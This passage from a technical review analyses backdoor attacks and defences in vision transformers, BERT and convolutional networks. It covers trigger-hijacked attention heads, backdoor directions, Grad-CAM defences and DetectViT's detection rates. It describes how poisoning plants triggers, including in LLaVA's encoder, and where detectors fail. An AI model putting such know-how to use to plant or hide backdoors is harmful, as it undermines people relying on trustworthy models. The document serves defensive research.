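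Jain and Wallace found an exception that is probably the most relevant result for backdoors. When a model detected diabetes from hospital records, shuffling its attention changed its positive predictions a lot. They attributed this to a few words that almost determine the label. A trigger is also a small part of the input that determines the label, so attention may matter more for a backdoor than for an ordinary film review.

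An LSTM, however, can carry information from one word to another without attention, while in a vision transformer the trigger's content can reach the class token only through attention. Some attention to a trigger patch is therefore necessary, but we can't tell from the design whether the patch needs an unusually large share.

### Switching off the heads

Lyu and colleagues switched off the hijacking heads in their backdoored models, those in which many tokens attend most to the trigger. The fall in ASR and in clean accuracy, in percentage points, was as follows:

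| Models | Fall in ASR | Fall in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, MNIST | 55.43 | 3.54 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68.23 | 4.85 |
| BERT, IMDB reviews | 27.16 | 20.16 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 27.34 | 19.33 |
| BERT, SST-2 sentences | 27.82 | 21.95 |

In the vision transformers, the attack success rate (ASR) fell far more than clean accuracy. In BERT, clean accuracy fell almost as much as the ASR, so those heads apparently also contribute a lot to predictions on clean inputs.

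This is the best evidence that the heads matter to the backdoor in a vision transformer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their attention. Lyu and colleagues set all the parameters related to a head to zero, from the attention step to the end of the layer, which removes the head's values along with its attention weights. The backdoor may have depended on the information these heads carried but not on such high attention to the trigger.

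They also don't report switching off the same number of *random* heads. On MNIST, they may have switched off nearly a quarter of the heads. A backdoor might be more fragile than ordinary classification and fail when almost any set of that many heads is switched off. The small loss of clean accuracy shows that the models still worked, but it doesn't rule this out. A good control would take the random heads from the same layers as the hijacking heads, since those are mostly in the deeper layers.

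Switching off the hijacking heads didn't eliminate the attack either. The average ASR was still about 42% on MNIST and 28% on CIFAR-10, calculated by subtracting the falls from the averages before the intervention. Only a few percentage points of this can come from models that had no hijacking heads to switch off. Other heads may account for the rest, including heads that attend to the trigger but fall below the threshold. Huang and colleagues describe *all* heads converging on a small visible trigger. If that happened here, many of the heads left on were also attending to it.

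*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) comes closer to testing the attention pattern, though in language models. It replaces one head's attention weights with equal weights on the current token and all earlier ones, and leaves the values unchanged. Doing this to single heads in the layers most important to the backdoor lowered the ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. So where the heads attended did matter in these models. But the defence merges unknown backdoors with known ones, which may make the attack unusually dependent on a few heads.

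### Replacing attention, or adding more of it

Subramanya and colleagues replaced the attention layers in ViT-Small with layers that mix the patches in fixed proportions, and trained this version and the original from scratch on ImageNet. The replacement layers learn their proportions during training and then use the same ones for every image, so a trigger can't raise the share its patches get. The team poisoned the data and retrained only the classification head, as in their other tests.

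| | ViT-Small with attention | ViT-Small with fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before poisoning | 78.19% | 72.65% |
| ASR, BadNets | 69.00% | 54.40% |
| ASR, HTBA | 56.20% | 37.40% |
| ASR, WaNet | 27.40% | 20.40% |
| Mean ASR | 50.86% | 37.40% |

So attention seems to make the model more vulnerable, but an attack can succeed without it. The version with no attention weights still gave the target label to more than half of the images with a BadNets trigger.

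Subramanya and colleagues suggest that attention lets a few trigger tokens dominate the features. If that were the whole explanation, replacing attention should lower the ASR more for pasted patches than for WaNet, which has no trigger patch. Among the patch attacks, the ASR fell by a third under HTBA but only about a fifth under BadNets, compared with a quarter under WaNet. The fixed-mixing model is also worse at recognising images in general, so its features may be worse at representing a trigger, which may account for part of the drop.

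Lyu and colleagues ran the opposite experiment in their work on attention-enhancing attacks. They added a term to BERT's training that rewards heads for attending to trigger words, then tested five attacks against two defences, with and without changing the labels of the poisoned texts. The ASR rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, in one case from 22.8% to 100%. Every test had a defence running, so some of the gain could come from evading the defence rather than from a stronger backdoor.

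Lyu's dissertation also reports that the ASR rises with the share of attention the training pushes onto the trigger, and attacks work well once this share exceeds 60%. The number of heads involved makes little difference. This is decent evidence that attention can help an attack, but it isn't a clean test of cause, because the extra term changes the whole model during training, including its values and later layers.

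### A direction that stands for the trigger

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (March 2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the tokens' states instead. They used ViT-Base models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned. Their method requires knowing the trigger, so they present it as a way to study backdoors rather than a defence.

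They ran each image through the model with and without the trigger and subtracted one set of internal states from the other. The average difference in layer *l*, over *N* images, is the *backdoor direction*:

$$r^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x^{l}_{n,\text{trigger}} - x^{l}_{n,\text{clean}}\right)$$

If the trigger changes one image's state by (2, 1) and another's by (4, −1), the direction is the average of the two changes, (3, 0). Averaging keeps the effect the trigger has on every image and cancels the effects that depend on the particular image. One version of the direction uses the class token alone, and another uses all the tokens joined together.

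If the direction controls the backdoor, adding it to the states of clean images should produce the target label, and subtracting it from the states of triggered images should restore the original label. They tested both changes in one layer at a time and, for each model, chose the layer where the combined effect increased most over the previous layer.

They also removed the direction from the model's weights. With *r* scaled to length 1, they replaced each matrix *W* that writes into the tokens' states by

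$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^{\top} W$$

Editing the patch embedding and the output matrices of every attention step and feed-forward network stopped every layer from adding anything along the direction *r* to a token. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and a layer would have added (3, 2), it now adds (0, 2).

The averages for the 33 models with an ASR of at least 90% were:

| Intervention | Images given the target label | Triggered images given their original label |
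|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% (triggered) | 2.1% |
| Add or subtract, class token only | 67.6% (clean) | 21.3% |
| Add or subtract, all tokens | 93.7% (clean) | 53.8% |
| Remove from the weights | 6.7% (triggered) | 64.7% |

Removing the direction lowered average clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. It brought the ASR below 5% for every attack except the blended one on CIFAR-100, where, for example, one model's ASR fell from 99.5% to 53.9%. This is strong evidence that a single direction controls most of these backdoors. Subtracting the direction worked less well than removing it, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the strength of the change or apply it in several layers.

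#### Patch triggers and stealthy triggers

The layers in which these changes worked depended on the trigger. For fixed triggers, such as a pasted patch or a Hello Kitty blend, adding the all-token direction produced the target label from the earliest layers. This is expected for a patch, because an early all-token direction is concentrated at the trigger's position, so adding it is almost the same as pasting the trigger on the image.

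Adding the direction to the class token alone generally had no effect in the early layers. The effect then rose sharply over two or three layers, which shows roughly when the trigger's information reaches the class token. The rise came earlier for stealthy triggers, which make small changes all over the image. With SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image, it began around layer 5 or 6 of 12. In a DeiT-S fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, the class-token direction worked only in the last few layers for BadNets, but from about the middle layers for WaNet.

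Karayalçin and colleagues think that the model can detect a stealthy trigger in each token separately, whereas a fixed trigger needs different detectors in different positions. The late arrival of patch triggers also fits where Lyu and colleagues found most of the hijacking heads. Those heads could plausibly deliver the trigger's information to the class token, but nobody has checked this in the same models.

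Two other tests showed a similar split. Karayalçin and colleagues searched for tiny pixel changes that cause a wrong label. In models backdoored with WaNet or BPP, another stealthy attack, the changes that led to the target label often moved the class token along the backdoor direction in the middle layers. In BadNets models, they did so only near the end of the network, where the movement may just reflect the prediction itself. The researchers also compared the early layers' output weights with the classification head's weights for each class. This easily exposed WaNet and BPP models but failed for patch triggers such as TrojanNN.

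#### Does it test attention?

Karayalçin and colleagues don't show whether attention on the trigger causes the wrong prediction, because they never set or measure an attention weight. Their edits can still change attention indirectly, since each layer computes its queries and keys from the edited states. Removing the direction might stop the trigger patch from attracting attention, or it might leave the attention unchanged and remove what the patch passes on. The attack success rate would fall in both cases.

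When the direction was added to the class token, the model gave the target label to two thirds of clean images, which had no trigger patch to attend to. So once the trigger's information is in the class token, the model doesn't need to keep attending to the trigger. In the last layers, though, the direction may be little more than "predict the target class", which would make the result less interesting. We also can't tell from this result whether the information could have reached the class token without concentrated attention.

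A more direct test would swap the attention weights and keep the values. Rašajski et al. (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, do this in a vision model that analyses facial behaviour. They replace the learned weights *a* with random weights *ã* that also add up to 1, and treat the difference between the two outputs as the direct effect of attention:

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{effect}} = \hat{Y}_{x,a} - \hat{Y}_{x,\tilde{a}}$$

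This comparison is used to train better models, but it could also be applied to a backdoored model and a triggered image. Replacing the attention weights with random ones would disturb attention to the whole image, so for a backdoor it would be better to use the weights from the same image without the trigger.

### One route among several

Concentrated attention on a trigger is not enough to cause the wrong label. In the HTBA experiments, the clean and poisoned versions of ViT-Base had identical attention weights because the encoder was frozen. The poisoned version gave the target label to 61.4% of triggered images, whereas the clean models in Subramanya and colleagues' 2022 preprint never did. The two versions differed only in how the classification head used the class token. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) shows that an attacker can add a working backdoor to a vision transformer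 by replacing a single attention head, but this changes the head's values as well as its attention.

Concentrated attention doesn't seem to be strictly necessary either. A backdoor still works when fixed mixing replaces attention, and Yuan and colleagues' misaligned white square usually worked with no visible concentration in their attention maps. Neither result settles the question for an ordinary vision transformer, because the first comes from a different architecture and the averaged maps in the second could hide concentration in a few heads. Warps and faint blends are clearer evidence, because they can work without any single patch for attention to concentrate on.

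Concentrated attention is probably one way a trigger can cause the wrong prediction, and an important one for small pasted triggers when poisoning changes the encoder. The head-removal results on CIFAR-10 would be hard to explain if the removed heads did not contribute to the wrong prediction. It is still unknown how much of their effect comes from the attention weights and how much from the values they carry.

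## How does trigger detection in a convolutional network differ?

In *BadNets*, a small sticker can control the label that a backdoored sign classifier assigns. These classifiers were convolutional networks with no attention weights, so a defender has to use feature maps to find the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues report that this method fails, but two earlier defences relied on feature maps and worked well.

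### From a local filter to a label

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. At each position, each filter multiplies the pixels underneath by its weights and adds up the products to give its response. Suppose the trigger is a 3 by 3 checkerboard with white corners and a white centre, where white is 1 and black is 0. A filter with a weight of 1 on the white squares and −1 on the black ones gives 5 on the trigger, 1 on a plain white area and 0 on a plain black one. The filter uses the same weights everywhere, so its response is 5 wherever the attacker pastes the trigger. All the responses of one filter make up a feature map, also called a *channel*.

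The next layer combines neighbouring responses. The area of the image that can affect one response is its *receptive field*. After *L* layers of 3 by 3 filters, its width in pixels is

$$r_L = 1 + 2L$$

Ten 3×3 convolutional layers with stride 1 give a receptive field 21 pixels wide. At that rate, information would need 112 layers to travel from the edge of a 224-pixel image to the middle. Real networks shrink the grid between layers, so the receptive field grows much faster. The last layer of ResNet50 has a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide, which is larger than the image, although pixels near the center of the field usually matter much more than distant ones.

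ResNet50 then averages each channel over its 7 by 7 grid and passes the averages to the classification head. Every position has the same weight, 1/49 or about 2%, whatever the image shows. A response of 49 in a single cell raises the average by only 1, so a small trigger has to produce very large responses or affect many cells.

In the first layer of a vision transformer, the class token can take information from a patch in the far corner of the image. The attention weight on that patch depends on the image, so the same patch could get 0.5% in one photograph and 40% in another. A trigger in a transformer can therefore increase its own weight, while a trigger in a ResNet can only change the responses that the network averages.

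### Channels that respond to the trigger

Training on poisoned images can produce channels that respond mainly to the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) examined a face-recognition network whose trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. Some channels in its last convolutional layer were nearly inactive on ordinary faces but active when the sunglasses appeared.

They then removed channels from that layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs, and recorded what happened to the backdoor. They did the same for a network that recognises spoken digits and for a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note as the trigger. By the time clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. (The sign attack has no target label, so its ASR measures the loss of accuracy.)

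The ASR fell sharply only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the channels, many of which were inactive with or without the trigger, so this result doesn't show that only a few channels carry a backdoor. An attacker can also train a network to use the same channels for clean inputs and the backdoor. When Liu and colleagues did this, pruning failed to remove the backdoor.

*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses peak activations instead of averages. It used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with German traffic signs and a small square as the trigger. The trigger sharply raised the highest activation in the last convolutional layer. The defense therefore sets its pruning threshold at the highest activation that clean images produce, about 32.3, and gradually lowers it. Peaks suit a small trigger because it may affect only a few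 positions and hardly change a channel's average.

The most direct measurement comes from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They ran the same images with and without the trigger through a ResNet18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, and measured how much each channel changed. For channel *k* in layer *l*, the *trigger-activated change* is

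$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x_n) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x_n))\right\rVert_2$$

where *F* is the channel's feature map and δ(*x*) is image *x* with the trigger added. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest.

A defender can't calculate this score without the trigger. Zheng and colleagues therefore use the weights to calculate an upper limit on how much each channel's output can change for a given change in the image. Most of the outlying channels also had an unusually high limit, so the defence removes channels whose limit is far above the average for their layer.

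These channels are the nearest convolutional equivalent of the hijacking heads in Lyu and colleagues' transformers. Their feature maps should also peak at or near the trigger, so a network with such channels contains information about the trigger's position. But Grad-CAM adds up all the channels in a layer (2,048 in the last layer of ResNet50), and other channels can outweigh those that respond to the trigger.

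### Two defences in which Grad-CAM worked

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, used Grad-CAM to find suspicious regions and then tested whether those regions could change the labels of other images:

1. Divide the image into segments, classify each one, and keep the two most confident classes other than the predicted class.
2. Make a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep everything above 15% of the maximum. Subtract the corresponding regions for the other two classes to get narrower candidates.
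3. Paste each candidate on 100 clean images and count how many the model then assigns to the predicted class. Repeat with random noise in place of the candidate and record the model's confidence.
4. Flag the image if the candidate changes many labels while the noise leaves confidence high, judged against results for clean images.

The subtraction in step 2 matters because Grad-CAM doesn't always isolate the trigger. In one face-recognition example, the map covered both the trigger and the person's face.

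A backdoored VGG16 trained on faces gave the target label to 368 of 400 triggered images. SentiNet flagged 365 of those 368 and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the clean images. On a *BadNets* stop-sign detector with a yellow flower as the trigger, SentiNet flagged 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean images. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a coarser heatmap, 12 by 12 instead of 16 by 16, but the two tests also used different networks, images and triggers.

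These detection rates don't show how closely the candidate region matched the trigger. A test on a clean VGG16 is more informative about position. Chou and colleagues put two adversarial patches in each image, and the method recovered substantial, separate parts of both in 97.4% of cases. So Grad-CAM can locate patches that strongly affect a convolutional network, at least when they are large.

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, removed the trigger instead of flagging the image. Their defence cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and fills it by *inpainting*, in which a second network generates plausible content from the surrounding image. It chooses the size of the region by removing as much as possible without losing much accuracy on clean images. Before the defence, all four backdoors had an ASR of 100%. The results afterwards, in percent, were:

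| Images | Network | ASR | Accuracy, triggered images | Accuracy, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Six convolutional layers | 0.25 | 90.08 | 90.18 |
| German traffic signs | Seven convolutional layers | 0.00 | 96.64 | 95.13 |
| Belgian traffic signs | ResNet18 | 0.12 | 96.98 | 95.60 |
| Faces | VGG16 | 0.00 | 91.78 | 91.79 |

After the defence, the networks did better on triggered images than on clean ones for both sets of traffic signs. This suggests that the removed region was where the trigger was, since the defence mostly removes the sticker from a triggered image but removes part of the sign from a clean one.

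### Why did Grad-CAM fail in one case and work in the other?

The Belgian sign experiment is quite closely comparable to Subramanya and colleagues' test because both applied Grad-CAM to a ResNet18 and used triggers of almost the same size.

| | Hidden-trigger test | Belgian traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 224 by 224 pixels | 224 by 224 pixels |
| Trigger size | 30 by 30 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels |
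| Trigger position | Random | Middle of the sign |
| Trigger visible in training images | No | Yes |
| Share of training images poisoned | 0.05% | 10% |
| Layers trained | Classification head | Apparently all |
| Covered with | Black square | Inpainting |
| ASR before defence | 41.8% | 100% |
| ASR after defence | 42.6% | 0.12% |

Resolution can't be the main reason, because ResNet18's last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid in both cases. VGG16's last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid before the final pooling step, as fine as ViT-Base's patch grid. If Subramanya and colleagues made their VGG16 maps from this grid, the finer resolution was not enough to make blocking work. It may have helped a little, since VGG16 had the best trigger overlap of their three ordinary convolutional networks.

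Grad-CAM by itself isn't the reason either, since it worked on the traffic signs. But it may work only for strong backdoors, because of what its map measures. In a ResNet, each class score is a weighted sum of the channel averages plus an offset *b*. If *w* is the head's weight for channel *k* and class *c*, and *Z* is the number of grid cells, then before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_{ck}F^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} = y_c - b_c$$

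The map divides up the score of the predicted class exactly. However, it doesn't show what made that class overtake another one.

Suppose a photograph of a lighter scores 10 for "lighter" and 9 for "bee", with offsets of zero. Adding a trigger raises the "bee" score by 2 to 11, so the model labels the photograph "bee". If one cell on the lighter contributes 3 to the "bee" score and the trigger's cell contributes 2, the map is brightest on the lighter, even though the trigger changed the label. If the trigger's cell contributed 30, it would be the brightest spot by far. The sign model's ASR of 100% suggests that its trigger had a large effect like this, while the ResNet18 with the hidden trigger may often have had nearly tied class scores.

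The effect may have been weaker because the encoder was frozen. A frozen encoder can't develop new channels for the trigger, so the classification head has to use channels that already respond to similar colours and shapes. The experiments on trigger-sensitive channels don't apply to such a network, because they used networks whose convolutional layers could change during training.

Doan and colleagues started their face model from a pretrained VGG16 and trained only the last six layers, freezing the rest. If only layers with weights count, those six are three convolutional and three dense layers. Grad-CAM worked on this model, but the last convolutional layers, where Grad-CAM normally takes its feature maps, could still adapt to the trigger.

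No experiment isolates the effect of hiding the trigger during training. Subramanya and colleagues also attacked their convolutional networks with *BadNets*, again with frozen encoders. *BadNets* worked better than HTBA, with an ASR of 56.2% on ResNet18 and 52.4% on ResNet50, but they report blocking results for convolutional networks only under HTBA. If Grad-CAM also failed on the *BadNets* versions, hiding the trigger couldn't be the main cause of the failure.

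Their attack also used a single source class, so the poisoned model could associate "bee" with the combination of a lighter and a trigger. Doan and colleagues tested something similar with a backdoor meant to work on 50 of 170 people. Their defence reduced its attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, compared with a reduction to 0% for the backdoor that worked on everyone. If the target label depends on both the trigger and the person's features, a map might highlight both.

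Finally, the two defences use the same map differently. A single trigger-sized square covers only the brightest region. A method that removes a larger region, or keeps everything above 15% of the maximum as SentiNet does, can catch a trigger in the second-brightest region. Doan and colleagues found that removing a region without restoring it can lower accuracy by as much as 10%, similar to the losses from black squares on the ResNets. Inpainting restores the picture, so the model is more likely to predict the true class once the trigger is gone.

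The failure on ResNets seems most likely due to a weak backdoor in a frozen encoder combined with a strict test of the single brightest region, but this doesn't explain the result on PatchConv.

### PatchConv and the last step

PatchConv had a frozen encoder, the same hidden triggers as ResNet50 and a similar attack success rate (ASR), at 38.4% against 34.8%, yet blocking worked. For the unicycle and partridge pair, blocking reduced PatchConv's ASR from 32% to 16%, while ResNet50's rose from 30% to 34%. Subramanya and colleagues report that PatchConv's ASR fell in nine of the ten pairs.

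Both networks get their features from convolutions, but PatchConv gathers them with attention instead of averaging. In simplified form, if the features in cell *j* support class *c* by an amount *s*, and *a* is the weight of that cell, the score is

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_j a_j s_j$$

Average pooling gives every cell the same weight, so the cell with the most support is the brightest. With attention pooling, a cell's brightness also depends on its weight. Suppose the trigger's cell supports "partridge" by 3 and a cell on the unicycle supports it by 4. Average pooling makes the unicycle's cell brighter. If attention pooling gives the trigger's cell a weight of 0.3 and the unicycle's cell a weight of 0.1, they contribute 0.9 and 0.4, so the trigger's cell is brighter.

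This suggests that much of the gap comes from how a network gathers its features. However, PatchConv also differs from ResNet50 in its convolutional layers, its pretraining, and the 14 by 14 grid it keeps until the end. The heatmap methods differed as well. Perhaps Grad-CAM would find the trigger in PatchConv too, in which case the features or the finer grid could be responsible.

### Moving the trigger after training

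*PASTA*, which proposes an attack on vision transformers, reports another difference between the two kinds of network. Backdoors were trained with the trigger in one place and tested with it in others. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a 16 by 16 trigger learned in the central patch also worked in most other patches, which *PASTA* calls the *trigger radiating effect*. Averaged over all 196 positions, the ASR was 99.30% when the trigger replaced the pixels and 79.76% when it was a faint pattern added to them.

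In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a 3 by 3 trigger worked only at the exact position used in training. The average attack success rate was about 10%, roughly chance for ten classes. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet averaged 5.04% with one trigger and 7.52% with another.

This is surprising because a convolutional filter responds to the same pattern anywhere. The small network's two dense layers may explain part of it. If they receive the feature maps without averaging, they have separate weights for each position and can learn that the trigger matters in only one place.

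ResNet18 averages over positions, but *PASTA* moved its trigger one pixel at a time. The last layer of ResNet18 has one cell for every 32 pixels, so away from the edges, moving a trigger by exactly 32 pixels should shift its responses by one cell and leave the averages almost unchanged. A one-pixel move can change the responses themselves, because it changes which pixels are grouped together as the network shrinks the grid. The published maps for ResNet18 stop after 30 one-pixel steps, so they don't include the 32-pixel move, which should affect the averages least.

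The transformer had an easier test than ResNet18 because *PASTA* moved the transformer's trigger by whole patches of 16 pixels. That trigger was also larger than the 3 by 3 and 9 by 9 squares used on ResNet18. The ResNet18 triggers started in the top-left corner, where the transformer also did worse. When the transformer learned a faint trigger there, the trigger worked well only in the same row and column.

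Not every patch trigger works at other positions in a transformer. When *PASTA* trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a patch-sized *BadNets* trigger, the ASR was 99.93% at the training position but averaged only 1.17% over all positions. Success at other positions rises with the strength of the added pattern, from 67.01% for the faintest to 98.89% for the strongest, so it depends on the trigger as well as on the architecture. When a trigger does work elsewhere, a defender can't just check its training position.

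### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair comparison would change one factor at a time. Researchers could pretrain four networks on the same images with the same settings: ResNet50 with average pooling, ResNet50 with attention pooling, ViT-Base with a class token, and ViT-Base with its patch tokens averaged. They would then backdoor each network using either visible or hidden triggers, and train either the whole network or only the head. These 16 combinations would require 160 models for ten pairs of classes.

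The attack success rate (ASR) should be similar in all the networks compared, because a weak backdoor may be harder to find in any network. Researchers would have to adjust the share of poisoned images to match the rates, and the hidden trigger might still be too weak when the whole network is trained. They should measure overlap with the trigger only on successful attacks.

For every model, researchers would slide a neutral patch over the image and record where the target score falls most relative to the original class. They would also make Grad-CAM maps on a 14 by 14 grid, the resolution of ResNet50's second-to-last stage, and gradient-weighted attention maps for networks that have attention. As a control, they would cover a random region of the same size.

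If attention pooling makes the trigger easy to find in a ResNet50 with a frozen encoder, and averaging makes it hard to find in ViT-Base, the difference comes mainly from how the network pools features. If training the whole ResNet50 is enough to make Grad-CAM work with average pooling, Subramanya and colleagues' contrast depends largely on the frozen encoder. If the sliding patch finds the trigger in all four networks while Grad-CAM misses it in some, the heatmap is causing the misses.

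## Can attention reveal at test time that an image carries a trigger?

Huang and colleagues' DetectViT uses attention weights to detect whether a single image has a trigger. Blocking instead covers part of every image, and Lyu and colleagues' scanner checks whole models for backdoors.

DetectViT compares the attention heads within each layer and computes a separate score for each of two patterns. In *complete hijacking*, a visible patch trigger draws nearly all heads to one region. In *partial hijacking*, a faint blended trigger makes some heads focus much more narrowly than others, whereas on a clean image the heads focus about equally narrowly.

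### Do the heads agree too much?

Let *a* with superscript *h* be the class token's attention on the patches in head *h*, rescaled to add up to 1. The agreement between two heads is the cosine similarity of their lists of weights:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h,h') = \frac{a^{h}\cdot a^{h'}}{\lVert a^{h}\rVert\,\lVert a^{h'}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two heads' attention weights is 0 if the heads attend to entirely different patches and 1 if they divide their attention in the same way. In an image with four patches, suppose one head has the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). The dot product is 0.16, the product of the lengths is 0.52, and the similarity is 0.31. If the second head has (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) instead, the similarity is 0.98.

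DetectViT averages this over all pairs of heads in a layer and keeps the highest average from any layer:

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_{l}\ \frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'}\mathrm{sim}^{(l)}(h,h')$$

Two heads that spread their attention evenly over the whole image have a similarity of exactly 1, so a high score doesn't show that the heads focus on a small spot. This may be why clean images score quite high. In the layer with the strongest agreement, the average similarity was 0.84 for clean images and 1.00 for triggered ones under BadViT, the attack by Yuan and colleagues. Under another attack, TrojViT, the averages were 0.93 and 0.98, which leaves little room for a threshold between them.

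High agreement on a trigger also occurs in text models. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that attention heads are unusually similar when a backdoored text model processes its trigger.

### Do the heads differ too much in focus?

The second score uses *entropy*, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

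$$E^{(l,h)} = -\sum_j a_j^{(l,h)}\ln a_j^{(l,h)}, \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_l\ \mathrm{Var}_h\left(E^{(l,h)}\right)$$

Entropy is 0 when a head gives all its attention to one patch. It is largest when the head spreads its attention evenly, reaching 1.39 for four patches and 5.28 for 196. Heads with weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) both have an entropy of 0.94, so the variance of their entropies is 0 even though they attend to opposite ends of the image. A head with weights (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.17, and the variance between it and a head that spreads its attention evenly over the four patches is 0.37.

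This score can detect a trigger that captures only one of 12 heads while the other 11 spread their attention evenly over 196 patches. The average similarity is then 0.85, *lower* than if all 12 spread it evenly, so the first score would miss the change. But the variance of the entropies rises from 0 to about 2.1.

### Thresholds and results

Huang and colleagues compute both scores for 128 images that they presume to be clean. By default these come from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, so the defender doesn't need the model's training data. For each score they take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ and set the threshold at

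$$\tau = \mu + 3\sigma$$

DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold. For example, with a mean of 0.84 and an invented standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold for agreement would be 0.96. But if the mean were 0.93 and the standard deviation 0.025, the threshold would be 1.005, which no image could exceed because cosine similarity can't be greater than 1.

The tests covered four attacks. BadViT and TrojViT target image classifiers. BadCLIP targets CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and BadVision targets the vision encoder of LLaVA, a language model that can describe pictures. A successful BadVision attack makes LLaVA describe an aeroplane that isn't in the image. In each test, 5% of the images had a trigger.

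| Attack | Trigger | Test images | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | One optimized patch | Caltech-101 | 100% | 1.58% |
| TrojViT | Several optimized patches | TinyImageNet | 90.8% | 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | One optimized patch | ImageNet | 100% | 0.17% |
| BadVision | Optimized blend | COCO photographs | 96.0% | 3.00% |

The two right-hand columns are the *true positive rate* and the *false positive rate*. The BadCLIP figures are the most precise because they come from 2,500 triggered and 47,500 clean images. BadVision had only 100 triggered images, so the true rate behind its 96% could plausibly be from about 90% to 98%.

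DetectViT also adds little computation, because the model already computes the attention weights. Checking an image took between 0.012 and 0.023 seconds, including the model's forward pass. PatchProc, an older method that shuffles or drops patches and checks whether the label changes, took up to 0.83 seconds. In the three tests with labels, it caught 87% to 91% of the triggered images and flagged 18% to 27% of the clean ones.

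Huang and colleagues also tested each score alone. The agreement score detected 100% of BadViT and BadCLIP triggers and 90.4% of TrojViT triggers, but no BadVision triggers, which only the entropy score detected. This fits the two patterns well. However, the entropy score also detected 80% of BadViT triggers and 90% of BadCLIP triggers, which is surprising if a patch trigger makes all heads behave alike. The heads might all converge on the trigger in one layer while only some do in another, and both scores could then be high because each takes its maximum separately.

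The shape of a trigger doesn't always predict the pattern either. In a test of five further attacks, DRUPE used a patch trigger, but its detection depended almost entirely on the entropy score. DRUPE trains the encoder to keep triggered images statistically similar to clean ones, which seems to have suppressed the agreement between heads. Across the five attacks, DetectViT caught 93% to 99% of triggered images and flagged 0.6% to 7.1% of clean ones.

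### Why are there so many false alarms?

If the scores of clean images followed a bell curve, fewer than 0.15% of them would cross each threshold, but the actual false positive rates were mostly ten or more times higher. Most of the excess probably arises because the calibration images differ from the images the model sees in use, or because there are so few calibration images, rather than from the shape of the curve. Under TrojViT, 99.09% of the clean test images had agreement scores within three standard deviations of their own mean, so a threshold set on those images would have flagged at most 0.91% of them, whereas the iNaturalist threshold flagged 4.22% on agreement alone.

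The false positive rate depends heavily on the choice of calibration images. Under TrojViT, it was 20.33% with 64 food photographs from the Food101 collection and 11.81% with 128. For BadCLIP, Huang and colleagues tried seven sources in two sizes, and the 0.17% in the table is the lowest of the 14 results. With 128 images from any of the other six sources, the rate was between 2.65% and 8.52%. The true positive rate stayed at 100% throughout, so attention does separate BadCLIP's triggered images from clean ones, but it is hard to know where to set the threshold.

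A defender who has clean images of the kind the model will receive should calibrate on those. Even a few dozen might be better than a larger set of food photographs, although no experiment has compared the two.

### How many of the alarms are real?

The answer depends on how common triggers are. If a share π of all images has a trigger, *t* is the true positive rate and *f* is the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

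$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

In its best result, on BadCLIP, DetectViT flags 100% of triggered images and 0.17% of clean ones. If one image in 10,000 had a trigger, DetectViT would flag that image and about 17 clean ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real. In the test, 5% of the images had a trigger. At that rate, 10,000 images would give 500 real alarms and about 16 false ones, so about 97% of the alarms would be real.

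If one image in 10,000 had a trigger, a false positive rate of 2.65%, the lowest for BadCLIP with 128 images from another source, would produce about 265 false alarms alongside the one real alarm. Under TrojViT, fewer than half of the alarms are real even when 5% of images have a trigger.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person must check each flagged image, with 265 false alarms for every real one, people would soon stop looking. If the system only runs a second automatic check, such as covering the suspicious region and classifying the image again, a false alarm wastes very little computation.

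### What an alarm says about the model

TrojViT puts its backdoor in the classification head and, according to Huang and colleagues, leaves the encoder unchanged. As in the HTBA tests, a clean model would therefore have the same attention weights, and DetectViT would flag the same 90.8% of triggered images when run on the clean model.

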